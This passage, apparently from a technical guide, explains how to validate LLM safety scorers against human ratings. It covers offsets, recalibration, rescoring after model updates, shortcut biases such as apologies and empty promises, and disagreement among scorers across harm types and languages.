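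Both offsets are positive, so the scorer was too lenient on defense, where it rated chatbots as more resistant than the experts did, and too strict on harm.

Limits of agreement show how far individual scores can stray from the reference:

limits of agreement = offset ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the individual differences

If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between the limits, so the scorer could be anywhere from 28 points below the experts to 75 points above on a single defense transcript. Subtracting the offset of 23.8 would center this range on zero, but it would still extend about 51 points in each direction. With only 50 items, each limit is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way.

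The scorer's offset was largest on the defense transcripts that the experts considered unsafe. Suppose a company investigates every transcript with a defense score below 50. The experts give one transcript a 30, but the scorer gives it a 76, which is 46 points too high. Subtracting the average offset of 24 points lowers the score to 52, so the company still doesn't investigate. On the harm scale, the same kind of correction would make the most dangerous answers look about 16 points milder than the experts judged them, because the scorer's ratings of those answers were already close to the experts'.

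On both scales, the scorer was furthest above the experts at the low end, apparently because it made too little use of low scores. Jin and colleagues describe the scales as failing in opposite directions, as a low score means an unsafe transcript on the defense scale but a safe answer on the harm scale. Noise in the experts' ratings probably explains little of the gap at the low end, since their intraclass correlations were 0.91 for defense and 0.85 for harm.

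An offset also depends on whose ratings serve as the reference. One of the three experts was stricter than the others and never used the top of the harm scale. Rescaling that expert's harm ratings to the full range reduced the offset from 18.4 to 15.4 points.

Jin and colleagues conclude that they can use the scorer to rank chatbots but not to measure absolute risk. This is sensible, but even a ranking requires the scores to be off by a similar amount for every chatbot. Compared with the average of five other scorers, GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher on harm and answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. The twelve chatbots' average harm scores fall within 8.6 points of one another, so this gap of 5.3 to 6.5 points between GPT models and other families could change their order.

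### Pass marks and the choice of a scorer

Essay grading is a larger test of how strictness affects decisions at a threshold. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their strictness varied far more. On average, Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest model was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

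With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays received a passing human grade but a failing grade from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the stricter models. In one of the English sets, Sunkavalli used one trained grader as the standard. By that standard, the models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the other trained grader wrongly failed 4%.

Strictness had no demonstrated effect on which model looked best. Sunkavalli estimated each model's strictness on half of the essays, subtracted it from the model's grades on the other half, and ranked the models by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could not detect effects smaller than about 0.11, so they remain possible. A ranking by rho, which ignores a constant offset, would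 hardly have changed.

The way people give their ratings can have more influence on the choice of a scorer, because raters usually have to pick one answer even if they find two reasonable. Suppose 30 of 100 people call a reply toxic, and 21 of the other 70 think "toxic" would also have been reasonable. A filter that removes replies when at least half of people would accept the label should remove this one, since 51 people would accept it, but only 30% of the recorded ratings are "toxic".

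In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared ways of validating automated scorers, using nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks. They picked the top scorer by each of several measures of agreement with people, then tested it on two jobs. The first was filtering, measured by how often the scorer and people made the same decision to keep or remove an item at a given threshold. The second was estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. The standard method, which validates against single answers, picked scorers that did up to 31% worse than those picked with ratings that allowed several answers. In an example on the paper's code page, the best scorer, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth by the standard method.

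The 31% is a worst case and partly depends on simulation. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that the human datasets contained only single answers, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second one. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. Their method also applies only to a short list of possible answers, not to a score from 1 to 100. Still, a team can fix the problem with little effort by giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" option, or by having them rate about 100 items both ways and using those to adjust the rest.

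These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because Sunkavalli corrected the models' grades and kept the human reference fixed, while Guerdan and colleagues changed what the human reference records.

### Measuring errors near the threshold

The first repair is to report the average signed error and the limits of agreement next to rho. Suppose a scorer on a ten-point scale has an offset of -1 and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The limits of agreement are -3.9 and +1.9. If the threshold is 7, the scorer misses about half of the conversations that people rate 8, because it scores them 7 on average. Adding a point to every score cuts that to about a quarter. To miss only 5% of them, the team would have to lower the threshold to about 5.5 as well, and accept the extra alerts. (These figures ignore rounding to whole grades.)

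An average offset over all traffic can hide large errors on serious conversations. If 95% of conversations are harmless and the scorer gets them exactly right, it could score every serious conversation three points too low and still have an average offset of only -0.15. Breaking the offset down by severity, as Jin and colleagues did, would reveal the problem.

Such a breakdown can also mislead when the human ratings are noisy. If a grader happens to mark an essay too low, the model will seem to have marked it too high. Sunkavalli avoided this on the English essays by grouping them by one grader's marks and measuring the models' errors against the other grader's. On two of the four sets, all the models became stricter, relative to the human grader, as the essays got better. The pattern was absent on the third set and mostly reversed on the fourth. A team therefore has to check its own material,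 which requires at least two independent ratings per item.

### Recalibration

A team that knows how a scorer's errors vary along the scale can convert its scores into estimates of what people would have said. The simplest conversion subtracts the offset. Isotonic recalibration is more flexible, because it assumes only that a higher score should never mean less harm. It works as follows:

1. Group the human-rated conversations by the scorer's score and average the human ratings in each group. Suppose scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have average human ratings of 3, 5, 4, 6 and 8.
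2. Find neighboring groups in the wrong order. Here, conversations that score 6 have a higher human average than those that score 7.
3. Merge those groups and give both their joint average, which is 4.5 if they are equally large. Repeat until no average is lower than the one before it.
4. Replace each new score with the average for its group. An 8 becomes a 6, and a 9 becomes an 8.

Jin and colleagues applied isotonic recalibration to their harm scores, which lowered the twelve chatbots' averages from 69–78 to about 52–56. The chatbots' order stayed similar, with a rho of 0.92 between the rankings before and after recalibration.

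For a single threshold, recalibrating the scores has the same effect as moving the cutoff. In the example, acting on a recalibrated score of 6 is the same as acting on an original score of 8. This can correct a scorer that is too strict or too lenient, but it can't separate serious conversations from harmless ones any better than the original ranking did. An exception is recalibrating each type of harm separately, which can improve the order of a mixed set if the scorer is stricter on some types than on others. A single correction can still leave many errors. In Sunkavalli's results, subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-graded essays reduced the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. More than a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

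Flexible conversions also need a lot of data. Across Sunkavalli's models, the root mean squared error on new essays was 191 points without correction. Subtracting an offset reduced it to 167 points with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line conversion based on 100 essays reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of the model's grades to the human one, did worse, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the small sample. Isotonic recalibration has the same weakness, which in triage would be worst at the top of the scale, where there are few human-rated examples.

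The conversion also depends on how common harm is in the sample. In a validation set where half the conversations are serious, 60% of those that score 7 might be serious. If only 2% of live traffic is serious and the scorer behaves the same way, that share drops to about 3%. A team should fit the conversion on a random sample of live traffic, or weight its validation sample to match.

### Rescoring a fixed set after each update

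Recalibration applies to one version of a scorer, and companies that provide models replace them often. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 essays:

| Update | Change in average grade | Correlation with human grades, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | -133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | -19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
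| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | -71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

The correlation never fell and never rose by more than 0.03. A team that monitored only this number would have approved the move to Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the average grade by 133 points. Weighted kappa was more informative. It clearly changed in four of the five updates, and for Sonnet 4.6 it dropped from 0.36 to 0.25. But a team can't tell from a drop in kappa whether the new version is stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

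The most direct check is to keep a fixed set of items, score it with both versions and average the differences. With 20 essays, this method had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift required about 100 essays. For a 90% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of items is

items = 10.5 × (standard deviation of the score changes / smallest shift that matters)²

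If the change in an item's harm score between versions has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team needs about 24 items to detect an average shift of one point and about 95 to detect half a point. The test set should include many items near the threshold, and the team should also count how many cross it, because an update that raises mild scores and lowers severe ones could leave the average unchanged and still remove most of the alerts.

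The team has to store the old version's scores in advance because the old version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did when the provider withdrew access during Sunkavalli's study. Hosted models can also change under the same name, which is a reason to rescore the set on a schedule as well as after announced updates. A new prompt is also a reason to rescore. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the models' order from strictest to most lenient stayed similar in Portuguese (Kendall's tau was 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

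Rescoring a fixed set of human-rated conversations can reveal changes in the scorer, but not in the traffic or the policy. Dobi and colleagues list shifts in content and policy, along with model updates, as reasons to keep checking automated labels against human judgment. If users adopt a new slang term for a drug, a scorer that doesn't recognize it will give the fixed set the same scores as before, while new conversations that use the term fall below the threshold. If the company changes its definition of serious harm, the human ratings of the fixed set become out of date. People therefore need to rate fresh samples of traffic, including conversations that didn't trigger an alert, and rerate the fixed set when the policy changes.

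## Scores that rank well for the wrong reasons

A scorer can put conversations in nearly the same order as people do without detecting harm, by following a feature that accompanies harm in the validation set. For example, chatbots often apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so a missing apology is a fair sign that a response is harmful.

Suppose a team validates a scorer on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. Apologies appear in 40 of the harmless responses and 2 of the harmful ones. A scorer that flags every response without an apology flags 48 harmful and 10 harmless responses, and its rho is 0.77. The team then switches to a chatbot that apologizes in a fifth of its responses, harmful or not. The scorer now flags 40 of 50 harmful responses and 40 of 50 harmless ones, and its rho is 0.

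No coefficient computed on the first 100 responses would reveal the problem, because rho, kappa and recall depend only on the scores and the ratings. A scorer that correctly interpreted every response could have produced the same scores. Language models process much more than apologies, so their scores probably depend on both real signs of harm and features like apologies. The team needs to know how much of the correlation comes from each.

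### Apologies, sources and length

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured how much artifacts, their term for surface features of a text that have nothing to do with its safety, affect a model's verdict. Eleven models from 2023 and 2024 compared pairs of chatbot responses on subjects such as misinformation, toxicity and self-harm, and either picked the safer response or declared a tie.

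One test paired each response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The net preference is the share of pairs in which the altered copy won minus the share in which the original won. In the other test, which was closer to normal use, the models compared responses from two chatbots. The researchers then altered all of one chatbot's responses and measured how much its win rate changed.

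| Artifact | Alteration | Net preference in near-identical pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Put an apology and a refusal before the response | -49 to +97 | -8 to +15 |
| Authority | Add a fake source | -48 to +2 | -8 to 0 |
| Verbosity | Reword at greater length with the same meaning | -25 to +8 | -2 to 0 |
| Halo | Add a friendly offer of further help | -17 to +10 | -1 to +2 |
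| Position | Swap the order of the two responses | -36 to +64 | -29 to +18 |

The figures give the range across the eleven models in percentage points. For position, a positive number means a preference for the response that came first. Position matters only when a scorer compares two items, so it doesn't affect a scorer that grades conversations one at a time.

GPT-4 Turbo's net preference of 97 points for the apology is the most extreme result, but this test is better at detecting a bias than at measuring its size, because even a tiny preference decides the outcome when two texts are otherwise identical. Some people might also find the apologetic copy marginally safer. The changes in win rate better indicate the practical effect. They are much smaller, but a 15-point change could easily reverse a comparison between two similar chatbots.

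Agreement with people did not reliably predict which models were least affected by the artifacts. Llama 3 70B matched the human majority most often, on 71% of pairs, yet had a net preference of 66 points for apologies. Command R Plus matched it on only 62%, the joint lowest figure, but was barely affected by any artifact in the near-identical pairs. Across the eleven models, the rho between human agreement and the strength of the apology bias (in either direction) is 0.33. Models that agreed more with people were, if anything, slightly more biased, but eleven models are too few to establish a link.

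Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also took the majority vote of three models, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. This reduced the effects but did not eliminate those of apologies and position.

### Refusals and empty promises

A validation set made up of refusals and fully harmful answers is easy to rank. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, built a harder one. For each harmful request they collected four harmful answers and eight harmless ones:

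- a refusal, a warning and a suggestion of something safer
- three answers to unrelated requests
- a repetition of the request
- an empty promise, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it

The irrelevant answers are harmful in other contexts, but they don't help with the request. Yang and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful.

One study tested GPT-4o with four published sets of grading instructions and then with its own, HarmJudge. A scorer gets full credit for a request if the harmless answer scores below all four harmful ones. If the harmless answer ties with the lowest-scoring harmful one, the scorer gets half credit, or none in the case of refusals.

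| Grading instructions | Refusals | Irrelevant answers | Repeated requests | Empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| PAIR | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning Eval | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| StrongReject | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| HarmJudge | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o separated refusals from harmful answers well with each of the instructions. With two of them, its result on empty promises was below 0.5, worse than if it had given every answer the same score. This is likely because a cheerful "Sure" often comes before a harmful answer, just as an apology often comes before a refusal.

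Clear instructions did not stop GPT-4o from scoring empty promises as harmful. Under the JailbreakBench instructions, an affirmative answer without harmful content must count as safe, yet GPT-4o gave such answers an average of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

An error like this can make a triage queue much worse while barely lowering the coefficient. Suppose 100 responses include 10 harmful answers, 10 empty promises and 80 refusals, and a scorer gives the promises the same high score as the harmful answers and every refusal a lower one. The AUC is still 0.94, because most of the harmless responses are refusals. But half of the 20 responses at the top of the queue are empty promises.

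The best existing method on this benchmark was a word count, which measures the share of words in a sample harmful answer that also appear in the response. It scored 0.82 overall, compared with 0.75 for the best published instructions. Yang and colleagues consider such measures promising, and used one to help train a small model that scored 0.97 on empty promises and 0.90 overall. But a word count can also rank well for the wrong reason. An empty promise shares few words with the sample answer because it is short. A long, harmless article on the same subject could share many, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

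### Agreement without following the policy

A scorer can also agree with people because its training gave it a similar idea of harm, even if it ignores the policy in its instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested this with 13 models in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026). Removing the safety policy from the instructions changed the models' average accuracy by no more than about 0.02.

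The researchers then changed the policy. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and another classified even neutral information about sensitive subjects as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. When the instructions used the labels "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety, the models changed more than twice as many. They could evidently apply the new definitions, at least in part, but their earlier training on what counts as unsafe interfered.

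A company whose policy matches common ideas of harm may never notice that its scorer is applying those ideas instead of the policy. If the company adds an unusual rule to the scorer's instructions, the earlier correlation is no evidence that the scorer will follow it. The team can score the same conversations with and without the rule and check whether the scores change for the conversations it affects.

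### Consensus among scorers

Agreement between several models does not rule out such errors, because models from one company tend to make the same mistakes and models from different companies can rely on the same shortcut.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example from scoring writing quality. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school tutoring business in China, praising its professional tone and formatting, although China had banned such businesses in 2021. When the models had to recall relevant facts before grading, Claude's score dropped to 6.5, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

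Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. In ratings of how acceptable the language was, the average correlation was 0.36 both between two models and between two people. The attenuation formula predicts about 0.36 between a model and a person if both are rating the same quality, but the actual correlation was 0.21. On task quality, which raters could check against stated requirements, the correlation between a model and a person was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people.

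Raising agreement among models doesn't necessarily bring them closer to people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade texts and identified the parts of the grading instructions on which the models disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those parts for clarity without seeing any human ratings. On the news summaries in SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha among the models rose from 0.58 to 0.65, while Kendall's tau with the experts' average changed by -0.007 (95% interval -0.037 to 0.021).

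As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other parts, chosen at random. The random rewriting left alpha almost unchanged, at 0.57, but gave a slightly higher tau with the experts than the targeted rewriting did (0.52 against 0.49), though this difference could be due to chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the targeted rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

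Han and Kim's explanation is plausible. When a model rewrites an instruction that has two possible readings, it has to use one of them, and without human ratings it has no information about which one people meant. They suggest using disagreement among models to find unclear instructions, and a small set of human labels to decide what those instructions should mean. None of these three studies is about harm scores, but harm policies contain plenty of wording that people and models could interpret differently.

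Agreement between models also varies with the kind of harm. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to score eleven chatbots' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts. The table shows the average Kendall's tau between each pair of scorers, and how far individual scores lay from the three scorers' mean on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of harm | Claude and Gemini | Claude and GPT | Gemini and GPT | Average distance from the mean |
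|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| Unfair treatment | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.046 |
| Ethical problems | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.038 |
| Unreliable information | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.057 |

Gemini and GPT agreed least about unreliable information, while Claude and GPT agreed about it more than about anything else. A team with only two scorers could conclude that this kind of harm is the easiest or the hardest to score, depending on which two it used. Scores for ethical problems were the closest together, but their order was not the most consistent. These scores were generally low, which left them less room to differ.

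In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether chatbot responses were safe. For requests about violence and crime, alpha among the models ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across languages. For automated decisions and for advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was about zero in all six languages, even though the models gave the same verdict in roughly three-quarters of comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it, while the other models usually rated it safe.

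Neither study compared its scorers with human raters, so the figures can't show which model is right. Even when two scorers agree, both could be wrong. But when they rank two conversations in opposite orders, at least one scorer must be wrong, so people can read those conversations first.

### Paired texts

The most direct test for a shortcut is to score two versions of a text that differ in one feature. If adding an apology to a harmful response lowers its score, the apology caused the drop. A correlation can't establish this, because harmful and harmless responses usually differ in many ways.

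The size of the change matters as well as its direction. If serious and mild cases are typically 4 points apart, an apology that lowers scores by 0.2 points will reorder only conversations that were nearly tied. A drop of 3 points could move a serious case out of the part of the queue that gets reviewed.

A scorer that gave every text the same score would pass this test. The team therefore also needs pairs that differ in harm but look alike, such as a useful answer and a useless one of the same length and tone. The empty promises in *HarmMetric Eval* are similar, since they sound cooperative but contain nothing harmful.

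Changing only one feature of a text is hard. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways that were supposed to keep its meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions of the same advice the same safety verdict in only 78% of comparisons. But some versions were more confident than the original and others more cautious, and confident financial advice may really be less safe. People should rate at least a sample of the altered texts to confirm that the harm hasn't changed.

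Paired texts can rule out a large effect only for the feature the team changed, and only on texts like those it tested. Asking the scorer to explain its scores is not a reliable way to find other features that affect them. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed a criterion and then marked it as passing.

### Length and topic

A team can also use the data it already has to look for shortcuts. The simplest check is to compute the rank correlation between the human ratings and the suspected shortcut alone. If conversation length has a rho of 0.55 with the ratings, a scorer with a rho of 0.60 may have added very little.

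A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for length:

partial rho = (a - b × c) / √((1 - b²)(1 - c²))

If rho is 0.60 between scores and ratings, 0.70 between scores and length, and 0.60 between ratings and length, then the partial rho between scores and ratings, controlling for length, is (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.60)/√((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)), or about 0.32. Much of the apparent validity could then come from length.

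Alternatively, the team can sort conversations into groups of similar length and compute rho within each. This doesn't assume that length has the same effect throughout, but it needs more data. The same method works for topic or alarming vocabulary. If every conversation in a group mentions explosives, the word "explosive" can't help the scorer rank them. To rank them well, the scorer has to distinguish a chemistry lesson from a plan to cause harm. Harm also tends to vary less within a group, so some drop in rho is normal even for a good scorer.

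A low rank correlation within groups of texts of similar length does not prove that the scorer uses length as a shortcut. Longer instructions may be more harmful because they contain more usable detail, and in that case controlling for length removes part of what the scorer should measure. A high correlation rules out length as the main explanation, but the scorer may still rely on another feature that varies within the groups. Paired texts can help settle doubtful cases.

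### Languages and user groups

A scorer can have a good overall coefficient and still work badly for one group, especially a small one. In *Safer or Luckier?*, none of the eleven models matched the human majority on more than 59% of the self-harm pairs, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) recommends separately checking agreement with people, stability across languages and stability across dialects.

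Scorers sometimes pass such checks. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared chatbots' responses to the same requests in different forms, including other languages. The scorer agreed with human labels (kappa of 0.86), and its reliability was stable across the forms. This is good evidence that the differences found between forms did not come from the scorer misreading foreign text.

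As with fraud and harassment, computing a separate coefficient for each group doesn't reveal an offset between languages. If a scorer rates every Hindi conversation two points lower than an equally harmful English one, the Hindi cases wait longer in a shared queue. To detect this, the team can compare the average signed error in each language, or translate conversations and score both versions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found one response that Gemini rated safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation, because it flagged the missing warnings only in Hindi.

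Translated texts don't fully represent how people write in a language, so the team also needs original conversations and raters who speak the language. The team may not know which dialect or user group each conversation comes from. Small groups give wide confidence intervals, and if a team checks twenty groups, one or two may look bad by chance. A low coefficient in a group is therefore a reason to collect more ratings there before changing the scorer.

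### Fresh traffic

All these checks can go out of date when users, chatbots or slang change. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts whose safety depends on terms or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the models' training data. Without an explanation of the new term, no model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.67. Adding the explanation raised F1 by 0.06 on average, but slightly lowered it for at least one model. A team that finds such a gap can sometimes narrow it by adding definitions to the scorer's instructions.

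Human ratings of fresh traffic, which a team needs anyway, also guard against the possibility that the scorer saw a public validation set during training. If rho falls on the fresh traffic, the cause could be a shortcut that no longer works, noisier ratings or a smaller share of harmful conversations. The team can narrow down the cause by having the same raters rate some old and new conversations together, and by drawing samples with a similar spread of harm.

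Even if rho stays high in new traffic, the scorer may still rely on a shortcut, because the feature it uses may accompany harm there too. The shortcut is tolerable while that link lasts, but only paired texts or a change in the traffic would expose it. People who know a scorer is in use may also adapt to it, so a coefficient from ordinary data does not measure how well the scorer handles deliberate evasion.
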